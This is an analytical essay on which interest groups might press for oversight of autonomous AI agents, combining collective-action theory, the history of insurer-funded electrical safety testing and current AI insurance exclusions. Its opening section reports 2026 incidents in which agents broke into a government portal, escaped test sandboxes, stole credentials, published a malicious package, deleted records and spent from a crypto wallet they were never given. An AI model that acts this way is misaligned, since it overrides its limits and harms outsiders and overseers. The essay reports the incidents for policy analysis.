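# Which interest groups will push for oversight of autonomous AI agents

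## Why people harmed by AI agents are hard to organize

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person or company, plans its own steps, and carries them out with little or no human approval of each step. It acts through software tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a programmer's command line. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls language models that produce content on request "copilots" and agents that carry out the whole task "autopilots". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. Operator could order groceries and book flights through an ordinary browser.

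Oversight of agents means any private or public arrangement that lets someone other than an agent's maker check, limit, stop or penalize what the agent does. A safeguard is a specific measure that makes an agent safer, such as a spending limit, a log of its actions, an identity check, or a requirement that a person approve each purchase.

Safeguards cost money, so someone has to press for them. The people harmed by agents are obvious candidates, but many are diffuse victims, meaning that each loses too little, or faces too small a risk, to find organizing worthwhile. Insurers, card networks, banks and unions already have staff, budgets and lawyers, but what they seek varies. A group may simply withdraw from the risk, as an insurer does when it refuses to cover agents, which protects the insurer but doesn't change the agent. It may impose a private rule, which is a condition set by contract,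 membership or technical access. For example, a bank might let an agent spend only up to a limit. It may also ask for public law, which binds even companies that have no contract with the group.

### The incidents of 2026

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a web portal of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public product. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On the Medicare portal, it found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of the program files and settings,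 and created a small test file.

OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by August 12, after reviewing its agents' past runs. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach for nine days.

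The reported damage was slight. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive". The government closed the portal and moved the data elsewhere, which presumably inconvenienced the researchers who relied on it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected both to the agent's behavior and to OpenAI taking "way too long" to tell the government. Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion.

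Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found its cases only because it looked for them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a hacking exercise and got into a real organization's systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

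In the incident that Anthropic rated the most serious of the three, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, took login credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in a fuller assessment in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to enter its database. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that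 the target was real.

Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27. The two it could reach at first had noticed nothing. The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. It also dropped the July view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, and called the models' conduct reckless.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October, most of them from May or June, which OpenAI had discovered or disclosed only months later. In one, on June 26, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, having reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September. Outsiders discovered at least one incident, when researchers led by a group named the Nightingale Collective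 found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The wiki had drawn about 20 edits in the previous decade, so it had few users left to complain.

Anyone trying to organize the victims of these incidents would have trouble finding them. The agency and the companies had not deployed the agents, and those that learned of a break-in mostly learned of it from the developer. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organizations affected. A customer whose record was in the copied database will probably hear about it only if the company tells them. The developers' counts may also be low, because Anthropic's first search missed a case. Detection could get harder too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tests of its Astra model found a substantial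 decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about misbehavior.

Australia reacted strongly, with a taskforce and a rapid review, but the injured party was a government, whose leader could take the matter up directly with OpenAI's chief executive. Several hundred strangers whose records are in a company database have no such access. The Medicare agent was also an internal model, and Anthropic's cases all came from tests, so they are weak evidence about the everyday losses that agents on sale may cause, such as a wrong purchase or a double booking. In late August, before the Medicare disclosure and before Anthropic mentioned deleted records, Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported no damage from the laboratories' incidents, though insurers were already reviewing their policies.

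### Olson's account of collective action

Even people who know that an AI agent has harmed them may do nothing. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, including those who did not help, so each member does best by leaving the work to others. In a larger group, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, and each contribution makes less difference.

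Suppose a safeguard costs agent developers $40 million a year and prevents $100 million a year in losses, so it is worth having. If the losses fall evenly on 20 million users, the safeguard would save each user $5 a year. A $2 million lobbying campaign that raises the chance of a rule requiring the safeguard by ten percentage points would then be worth 50 cents to each user and cost 10 cents per user. But users who don't contribute get the same protection, and collecting 10 cents from a stranger costs more than 10 cents, so nobody organizes the campaign.

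Put the same losses on four card issuers, the banks that supply customers with payment cards, and each stands to gain $25 million a year. The ten-point improvement is worth $2.5 million to each of them. Any one issuer would do well to pay for the whole campaign, even if the other three gave nothing. Olson called a group in this position "privileged". (If the issuers had to pay for the safeguard itself, no single one would spend $40 million to save $25 million, but four companies can meet in a room and agree on $10 million each.)

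If four developers share the cost of the rule, each pays $10 million a year, which is reason enough to hire lobbyists against it. So when the losses fall on users, only the rule's opponents organize, and society forgoes a net gain of $60 million a year.

However, issuers benefit from anything that rids them of the $25 million loss, and a safeguard is only one way to do that. An issuer that can refuse agents' payments, or change its terms so that the cardholder pays, no longer needs the safeguard. If it changes its terms, the loss goes back to the 20 million users, $5 at a time.

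Olson acknowledged that some large groups do organize. He thought they do so by offering members something outsiders cannot get, such as insurance, a professional journal or a job in a workplace that hires only union members, and that their lobbying is a by-product. People who have suffered small losses from AI agents have no such association to join.

Olson advised predicting political outcomes by weighing the interest groups on either side and paying less attention to opinion polls. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that AI companies are becoming such a group. Their strength will depend on how many votes they can deliver, where those votes are, how sympathetic the public is and how much money they have. Policymakers learn what harm the technology does mainly by watching it spread, and by the time they know which rule to write, the industry may be strong enough to block it. As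 a warning, Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle.

One remedy Callander proposes is to keep the AI industry divided, so that its companies compete in politics as well as in the market and reveal what they know about the technology in the process. Callander is writing about AI firms, but card networks and insurers might provide a similar counterweight from outside the industry, and they are already organized.

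### Who gains and who pays

Olson's theory predicts who will organize. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson used a related idea to classify the political contests that result, based on whether a rule's benefits go to a few parties or many and whether its costs fall on a few or many.

| Kind of politics | Who gains | Who pays | Example | A comparable rule for agents |
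|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Many | Many | Social Security | A testing institute that taxpayers fund |
| Interest-group | A few | A few others | Labor law, with unions against employers | A rule that moves losses from card issuers to developers |
| Client | A few | Many | Limits on competition among airlines | A license that only today's largest developers can afford |
| Entrepreneurial | Many | A few | Car safety law of the 1960s | A duty on developers to test agents and report incidents |

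Most agent safeguards belong in the entrepreneurial row because they would protect a large, scattered public at the expense of a few companies. The United States passed several laws of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s, although Olson's logic implies that they should hardly ever pass. Wilson credited policy entrepreneurs, who speak for people who have not organized, seize on a scandal and put the industry on the defensive. Ralph Nader did this for car safety, helped by the revelation that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate him. The method needs a scandal that the public can see, but agent incidents so far have come to light late and had few identifiable victims.

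The politics of a safeguard can change, however, depending largely on who bears the losses. Once the law or a contract makes four card issuers cover the losses from agents' purchases, the fight over the same spending limit becomes interest-group politics, with well-funded parties on both sides.

### Rules that serve their sponsors

The rule an organized group asks for may not be the one the public needs. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries commonly seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because the state can do things they cannot, such as keep competitors out. Economists call this regulatory capture. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938. Passengers paid higher fares as a result, but no passenger paid enough extra to make a fight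 worthwhile.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in 1983 that a self-interested group does better with a respectable partner. His example was the laws in the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians an argument they could repeat in public. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted to keep the laws because they gained a day without legal competition.

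The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, sees the same pairing in AI policy. In its account, safety advocates are the Baptists, most of them sincere, and large developers are the bootleggers, because costly rules hurt their small rivals more. It concludes that private rules are better than public ones, because users and developers will leave a private rule-maker whose rules don't work. This may be true for parties to the contract, but Services Australia and the security company that installed the PyPI package were outside it and had no such option. Private rules would protect them only if the law made developers pay for harm to strangers, which would give developers' insurers a reason to care about that harm.

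A rule can be good even if somebody profits from it. A company that sells identity checks for agents would gain from making them compulsory, but the checks could still stop fraud. Yandle's story is a reason to look at the details of a rule, such as whether it allows any check that works or only that company's.

### When diffuse interests win

Gunnar Trumbull, a political scientist, thought Olson's followers had misread the evidence. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), Trumbull examined consumer policy, credit, retailing, pharmaceuticals and farming in several countries and found that diffuse interests often prevailed. Trumbull argued that interest groups struggle more to establish legitimacy than to organize. Legislators and voters distrust narrow groups, and an industry that asks for a favor has to explain why anyone else should want it. Activists, officials and some part of industry can therefore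 form what Trumbull calls a "legitimacy coalition" by tying their aim to the public interest, such as protection against harm. Trumbull argued that this is why drug companies have had less influence on American pharmaceutical policy than people commonly suppose.

Trumbull's evidence is a good reason to doubt that unorganized people always lose. But a $5 loss still gives each of the 20 million users little reason to organize. When they win, it is because a better-organized group has taken up their cause for its own reasons, and those reasons strongly affect what protection the users get. Trumbull's coalitions also need a harm that people can recognize, which is less likely when only the developer knows that it occurred.

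Four questions help judge how far such an ally will go. The Medicare breach is a convenient test case because the same government was both the ally and the victim.

- Who bears the loss? The loss-bearer is the party that ends up paying, whoever was at fault. Services Australia bore it here, in staff time and a closed portal.
- Can the loss-bearer exit, meaning avoid the loss by refusing the business or passing the cost on, without making agents any safer? Services Australia could in part. It took the portal offline and moved the data to more secure systems, which did nothing to the agent.
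- What power does the loss-bearer have over agents? A gatekeeper is a company whose permission an agent needs in order to act, such as a bank, card network, broker or cloud host. Services Australia controlled only the door to its own server, and the agent got through it. The government behind it can investigate and legislate, and its inquiry was to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.
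- What rule does the loss-bearer ask for? Albanese's complaint about the delay points to a duty to notify victims promptly and through a proper channel. That would have brought the news to Canberra sooner. It would not have kept the agent out on June 19.

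## How fire insurers came to pay for electrical safety testing

In the 1880s and 1890s, American fire insurers had to pay for fires that electric light, then a new technology, was starting in buildings they covered. They helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety and whose UL mark still appears on electrical goods, rather than refuse the risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, offer this as a precedent for insuring AI agents. Many of them work for insurers or brokers, and the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so the precedent is worth checking against older records.

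### Fires without an obvious cause

In May 1881 Thomas Edison assured the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". By the end of that year at least 23 electrical fires had broken out in New England, according to the textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. The New York board issued five rules for installers that year. One required wires that could carry 50% more current than the lamps would draw, since an overloaded wire heats up. In a January 1882 bulletin, the Edison Electric Light Co blamed a rival technology, the arc light, for fires that had "somewhat prejudiced insurance people".

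Most insurers worried little at first, because they expected electric light to be safer than oil and gas. *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (Brearley, 1916), a history of the National Board of Fire Underwriters, reports that around 1892 the companies noticed losses rising among the properties they had considered safest. One member told the National Board that reputable merchants could not all have turned to arson at once, and blamed the "mysterious element" of electricity. In August 1892 the insurers' electrical inspectors held an emergency meeting in New York to agree on wiring rules.

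### Merrill's laboratory

William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, was then inspecting wiring for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters. He had urged the board to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but it declined. His opportunity came in Chicago, which was preparing for the World's Columbian Exposition of 1893. According to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorized history, miles of wire ran close to flammable façades of plaster and jute, and in 1892 the fair's insurers considered refusing to cover it. Two insurers' associations brought in Merrill to inspect the wiring. The fair's director of works, Daniel Burnham, strengthened the fire brigade, the water supply and the inspections. The insurers then wrote the policies, at least partly because of Merrill's work.

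In 1894 Merrill opened a laboratory upstairs in a Chicago fire patrol station, with about $350 of equipment. The first money came from the Chicago Underwriters' Association and the Western Union, a regional insurers' association. Some equipment manufacturers also backed the laboratory, because fires damaged their products' reputation. In 1895 it ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The National Board added a small allowance, and in 1903 a larger sum that helped pay for a fireproof building. Brearley (1923) wrote in *A Symbol of Safety*, whose copyright the laboratory held, that insurers had founded the laboratory "for purposes of pure self-interest".

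Accounts differ on how much insurers spent later. Crawford and Goh (2025), in *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management*, put the laboratory's budget at $300,000 by 1916 and describe a large annual cost to the National Board. Merrill objected to press notices that made the same claim, which he said did not match the published accounts, and mentioned a total contribution of a quarter of a million dollars. In 1917 the laboratory, which insurers had paid to start, separated its finances from the Board's and came to rely on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested. The Board also had a reason to want some distance, because one of its officials feared being drawn into lawsuits over products such as wire and fire hose.

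### How a switch won its listing

By the early 1920s, light switches went through lengthy testing before they were installed. The manufacturer submitted samples and paid a fee whether or not they passed. Engineers mounted the switches on a machine that snapped them on and off about twenty times a minute with the current flowing. Each switch had to survive 6,000 cycles, roughly the number a household lamp would go through in sixteen years. The engineers also tested for misuse, such as stalling a motor with the power on. When they set a ten-cent toaster on a pine board, flames enveloped it in six minutes. In 1916 about half of the products passed, according to Underwriters Laboratories.

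A council of outside experts, many of them from insurance companies, reviewed the findings. If the switch passed, the laboratory added it to a list it sent to insurers. From 1906 the laboratory also issued labels for individual products. A maker might submit a good switch and then sell a worse one, so the laboratory sent its inspectors to the factory and bought samples from shops. One manufacturer thought these visits unnecessary until they showed that none of its own inspectors was rejecting defective goods.

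The insurers then gave building owners a reason to care. Their local boards inspected property, and some used schedule rating, which charged an owner more for defects and less for improvements, as the historian Baranoff explains. An owner who wanted the best rate needed wiring that would pass the insurers' inspection. Inspectors could see how a wire ran through a house but could not judge its rubber insulation, so they looked for the label. Contractors therefore bought labeled goods and wholesalers stocked them, which gave manufacturers a reason to apply. The Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, a group of insurers that specialized in factories, was more direct. In 1899 it advised that every contract for electrical work should require fittings from its approved list.

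A 1922 auction in Brooklyn shows what a listing was worth. Dealers paid ten dollars a hundred for electrical receptacles after the auctioneer said they were approved. When the buyer discovered that they were not on the list, the auctioneer had to resell them and got four dollars.

### From insurers' rules to local law

A good switch can still start a fire if an electrician wires it badly, so insurers also wanted rules for installation. By 1896 the country had five incompatible electrical codes, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. Conflicting codes were a nuisance for manufacturers who sold nationwide, as they would later be for boiler makers. Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, organized the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules to merge the five. The conference sent a draft to more than 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, and the National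 Board adopted the result in place of its own rules, according to PASS National. The *National Electrical Code*, published in 1897, lists nine participating associations, which represented insurers, engineers, architects, fire officers, street railways and lighting companies.

The Code began as a private rule. Most wiring inspectors worked for insurers, and few worked for the government. Towns and cities made such rules law by writing them into ordinances, and their own inspectors began looking for the label too. Adopting the Code meant a town didn't have to write its own technical rules, and it pleased the companies that set local insurance rates.

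The National Board's parallel campaign on building construction shows how much pressure insurers could apply. The Board published a model building code in 1905, and many municipalities adopted it whole or with changes, as Crawford and Goh report. It also spent $183,635 examining 55 large cities and told them what to fix. Within eighteen months of its first report, 43 of the cities had spent a total of $5 million on their fire defenses.

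State legislatures were less cooperative. In the 1890s a model building law failed in New York after assembly members from Buffalo, Jamestown and several small cities tried to exempt their own cities. In 1923 Brearley wrote that electrical rules still differed between counties and townships of the same state. Trout and colleagues point out that no law has ever made UL's standards themselves compulsory. Electrical codes instead require certain products to be certified by an approved body, which may be UL or a competitor.

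Public law mattered because insurance covered only part of the country's property. By Baranoff's figures, close to 60% of the property that burned in 1890 had insurance. The owner of an uninsured building faced no higher premium for using cheap wire, but a city inspector could still reject the wire.

### Why insurers did not exclude electrical fires

Insurers could have protected themselves without making anything safer. They could have raised their rates for buildings with electric light or written an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy. Some insurers now write exclusions for AI.

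Insurers risked losing customers if they raised rates. Factory owners in New England had formed mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, and these had cut the cost of cover by insisting on fire protection. By 1883 they insured $350 million of property in Massachusetts and Rhode Island alone, and ordinary companies were losing the better factories to them. Customers also fought high rates politically. In 1885 Ohio banned insurers from agreeing on rates with each other, and 19 states had such laws by 1906. In 1892 the National Board's president told members that the old practice of taking a building as they found it and charging accordingly was "fast becoming obsolete". Insurers now wanted safer construction and offered lower rates in return.

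If insurers had excluded electrical fires, owners with electric light would have had little use for their policies. People bought fire insurance so that they could recover from a fire, and lenders relied on it when they gave credit. Insurers were able to leave a market altogether, as every out-of-state company did in New Hampshire in 1885 over a hostile insurance law, staying away for four and a half years. But they could do without the business of one small state. Electricity was spreading through every city and into the best properties, so an insurer that refused to cover buildings with electricity would have had fewer and fewer properties to insure.

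An exclusion would also have been hard to apply. Insurers in 1892 had trouble working out why their best properties were burning, and a fire often destroys the evidence of how it began. Brearley reports that people used to habitually blame fires of unknown origin on "defective insulation". An insurer that refused to pay for electrical fires would have had to prove the cause repeatedly, against customers who had good reason to claim a different one.

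Electrical fires were common enough that insurers noticed the trend and thought prevention worthwhile, but nobody was counting the fires well. When the National Board began to collect classified loss statistics, only about 14 of the 48 states required reports from individual companies, and these reports followed no standard form, according to *Statistics of the National Board of Fire Underwriters* (1956). The country did not have 48 states until 1912, so this describes a later period, and the records of 1894 were probably no better. Insurers could see from claims that something was wrong with electric light, but not which switch was to blame, which a laboratory could find out in an afternoon.

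That left the question of who would pay, which is Olson's problem again. Twenty or more companies might share the insurance on one large building, each taking $1,000 or $2,000 of the risk, so none had much to gain from preventing a fire there. But they already worked together through local boards, which set rates, inspected property and could shut out agents who undercut those rates. A few thousand dollars a year was a small expense when split among a board's members. Companies also found it easier to agree on prevention than on prices. The National Board had shrunk to 25 members by 1888, after years of quarrels over rates and commissions. It dropped those subjects, gave more of its attention to fire prevention, and had 104 member companies by 1896.

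The evidence for cooperation is the most direct, because associations, rather than any single company, paid for the laboratory. But cooperation was not enough, since the Boston board was also an association and had turned Merrill down. The Chicago insurers also had a large, famous customer they were afraid to cover without an inspection. Crawford and Goh emphasize a crisis of profits, and their most striking example is the San Francisco fire of 1906, which wiped out all the underwriting profit insurers had made since 1860. The fire helps explain why insurers kept spending on prevention, but it came twelve years after the laboratory opened. Earlier losses better explain its founding. According to the National Board's president, 645 fire insurance companies failed or left the business between 1860 and 1888.

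### Whether testing reduced fires

The fair is weak evidence. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says it ran "without a major electrical fire", but the longer authorized history reports that smaller electrical fires persisted. The fair was also a single site, open for one season, with an unusually strong fire brigade.

National figures show no fall in fire losses over the following decades. The country lost more to fire in 1922 than in 1906, the year of the San Francisco disaster, according to UL (2019). The totals are rough, since UL puts the 1906 loss at $350 million and Crawford and Goh put it at nearly $520 million. The higher loss in 1922 doesn't prove that testing failed, because prices had risen and there were more buildings and wiring to burn. Brearley noted that "defective insulation" had all but disappeared as a stock explanation for fires by 1923, and gave the laboratory much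 of the credit. This may reflect better wire or just better investigation. The same book attributes thousands of fires a year to overheated electrical appliances.

Later data are more encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of testing either. Fires in American homes fell from over 750,000 in 1980 to just over 350,000 in 2023, and Crawford and Goh credit much of the drop to codes and standards that grew out of the insurers' early work. But smoking also declined over those years, and smoke alarms became common. Trout and colleagues examine a narrower case, the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. UL published a standard for the device in 1996, and the National Electrical Code required it from 1999. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell by roughly a quarter, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.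 Home fires of all kinds were falling too, so the device can account for only part of that drop. Comparing towns that adopted the Code early with similar towns that adopted it late would be a better test.

The tests probably prevented some fires, since they kept products like the ten-cent toaster off the list, but how many is unknown.

### What householders and tenants did

None of the nine associations behind the 1897 Code represented householders or tenants. Policyholders did have political influence, but they used it mainly to bring prices down, and the leaders Brearley names in these fights were business people. Furniture manufacturers in Grand Rapids, Michigan, were behind an early bill against rate agreements. The New Hampshire law that drove out the insurers began with a wealthy hotel owner who was unhappy with the payment for a fire. Brearley wrote with the National Board's help and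 may have overlooked campaigns by ordinary policyholders. Still, Olson would have expected little lobbying from tenants who each had only a small stake in electrical safety.

Tenants also benefited, even those without insurance, because wire that doesn't overheat protects everyone in the building. But this protection covered only the dangers that cost fire insurers money. Merrill's first official test, in March 1894, was of asbestos paper, which he found to be fireproof but a poor electrical insulator. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work and that of the insurers helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos saved many people from fire, but it also killed people who inhaled it while mining, manufacturing or removing it, and fire policies didn't cover those deaths.

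## Why insurers exclude some agent losses and cover others on conditions

Fire insurers in the 1890s could hardly stop covering buildings with electric light. Insurers today can exclude AI losses more easily, at least in some kinds of policy, and many have asked regulators for permission to do so. Others still cover them, and a few sell policies written for AI. An insurer that excludes AI losses has little reason to care how safe a customer's agent is.

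### Silent cover

Most business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may pay for an agent's mistake much as they would for an employee's. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was under such policies.

Insurers dislike silent cover because they collect no premium for the risk and can't see how much of it they have taken on. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, a London insurance trade body, surveyed 144 market participants and found that insurers collected little data on their customers' use of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters still thought their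 customers managed AI risk adequately. Only one in five businesses told the consultancy Deloitte that they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

### The exclusions of January 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most American general liability insurers build their policies. General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or commits certain other wrongs, such as libel, which insurers call "personal and advertising injury". In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association of insurance agents, describes them:

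- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form that covers a company's products and completed work.

All three define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. An agent built on a language model easily fits this definition, since its plans and commands are generated text. Trout and colleagues point out that the definition does not distinguish a program that returns an answer and waits from an agent that acts over a long period.

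The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which includes more than harm that AI directly causes. American courts have often held that the phrase requires only some causal link, although they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favor. Suppose an agent that schedules a hotel's maintenance skips an elevator inspection. A technician later overlooks a worn part, and the elevator injures a guest. The technician's mistake was the more immediate cause, but the insurer could argue that the injury still arose out of generative AI. As of July 2026, no leading case had shown how courts would interpret the new exclusions, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication.

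W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professionals. It removes coverage for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity". CSIS points out that the insurer could invoke the exclusion even if a plaintiff only alleged that AI was involved.

The ISO exclusions don't change coverage for many everyday agent losses, because general liability policies never covered them. When an agent orders the wrong stock or pays the wrong supplier, it injures nobody and damages no physical property. Such losses belong under professional liability or cyber policies, if anywhere. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting further exclusions for agentic AI.

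It is unclear how many insurers use the exclusions. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG secured that option and said it had no current plans to use it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. That is a small number for a country with about six million employers, though the count may be incomplete.

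Most insurers were still silent on AI in September, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance, had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. By October the exclusions were spreading and brokers were urging clients to check their policies, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). Brokers, who find cover for businesses, have some reason to resist the exclusions. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

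### Why cyber insurers mostly kept AI in

Cyber insurance covers losses from events such as ransomware attacks and data theft. In August 2026 a Reuters report in Claims Journal found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, and rarely excluding AI risks. The insurer QBE called AI a "risk amplifier" and said it would still pay when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, calls cyber policies the most stable source of cover for AI risks.

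Cyber insurers probably still cover AI for the same reason that fire insurers kept covering electrical fires. Companies buy cyber insurance in case their computer systems fail or are attacked, and AI is becoming part of both the systems and the attacks, so a cyber policy that excluded AI would soon be worth little. A shopkeeper, by contrast, buys general liability insurance mainly in case a customer slips on the floor, and will still want it after the insurer excludes AI. An insurer can therefore exclude AI and lose little business when AI has little to do with why customers buy the policy.

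Most cyber policies pay out after a security event such as unauthorized access, so even one with favorable terms may not cover an agent that misuses access its owner gave it. In an example from Claims Journal, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. If a hacker had done this with a stolen password, the policy would normally pay for the investigation, the downtime and the legal costs.

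Here the company authorized the agent, so the insurer can argue that no such event occurred. The company can reply that it only gave permission to repair the network, so the agent's access became unauthorized once it went further. The answer may depend on how the policy defines "user". CSIS describes advice, written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, to check that definition. If it covers only employees and contractors, it may leave out a rogue agent. If the insurer wins the argument, the company bears its own costs, and people whose data leaked can recover only what the company can afford.

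Insurers may also decide that no cyber event occurred when an agent worked as designed but made an expensive decision, according to Claims Journal. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for losses that one AI model causes at many organizations at once.

### Ten thousand losses at once

Insurance works because customers usually suffer losses at different times. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies to companies that use agents, and each company has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. The insurer should expect 100 claims a year, or $100 million. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of the number of claims is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or just under 10, so in most years the total will be within about $10 million of the average. If the insurer charges $13,000 a policy, it collects $130 million, enough to pay the claims in more than 99 years out of 100.

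If all the agents instead run on one model and fail together, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but it consists of a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss. The standard deviation rises to about $1 billion. It would take 77 years of premiums to pay for one failure, so the insurer needs nearly $10 billion in reserve from the start. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting $10 billion at risk, that adds $50,000 to the price of each policy, five times its expected loss, and few customers would pay that much.

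Real agents fall between these extremes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80% of the market for the models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues. Spreading the 10,000 policies evenly over three models that fail independently would still leave about a 3% chance each year of losing $3.3 billion or more. Trout and colleagues note that most developers of AI applications keep a rival provider's model as a backup, which helps when a model goes offline. A backup helps less when the model keeps running but behaves badly. For example, in 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later, after many users found the model sycophantic.

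Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Insurers protect themselves by limiting each policy to tens of millions of dollars and by excluding losses that begin with a failure of the underlying model. This exclusion also removes their financial stake in the model, although a defect in it could harm the most people.

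The exclusion is hard to apply, however, because the insurer has to work out whether the model or the customer's poor setup of the agent caused the loss. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same instructions on the bare model and examining records of the agent's actions. An insurer that wants to refuse such claims therefore has its own reason to make customers keep logs, which may also help an injured outsider prove what happened.

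### Policies that name AI

Some insurers sell affirmative cover, which names AI losses and says that it pays for them. CSIS and Big I describe several products:

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system that misses an agreed accuracy target or error rate | Insurer and customer agree on the target beforehand |
| Armilla AI | Underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
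| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses from AI | Up to $50 million |
| Testudo | Claims over AI errors, copyright, injury, property damage and leaked data | Excludes companies that develop or sell AI; no "invasive" audits |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies developing or deploying their own generative models |

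Conditions can leave out the customers who most need cover. AXA XL's AI policy, for example, doesn't cover companies that only use ChatGPT. Unlike companies that build their own models, they can't show the insurer how the model was trained and tested.

These insurers have little influence over how the largest developers train their models, because they would pay only a small part of those developers' losses. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. Insurers have more influence over smaller companies that build or use agents, especially if those companies' clients require proof of insurance.

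### The case for insurers as regulators

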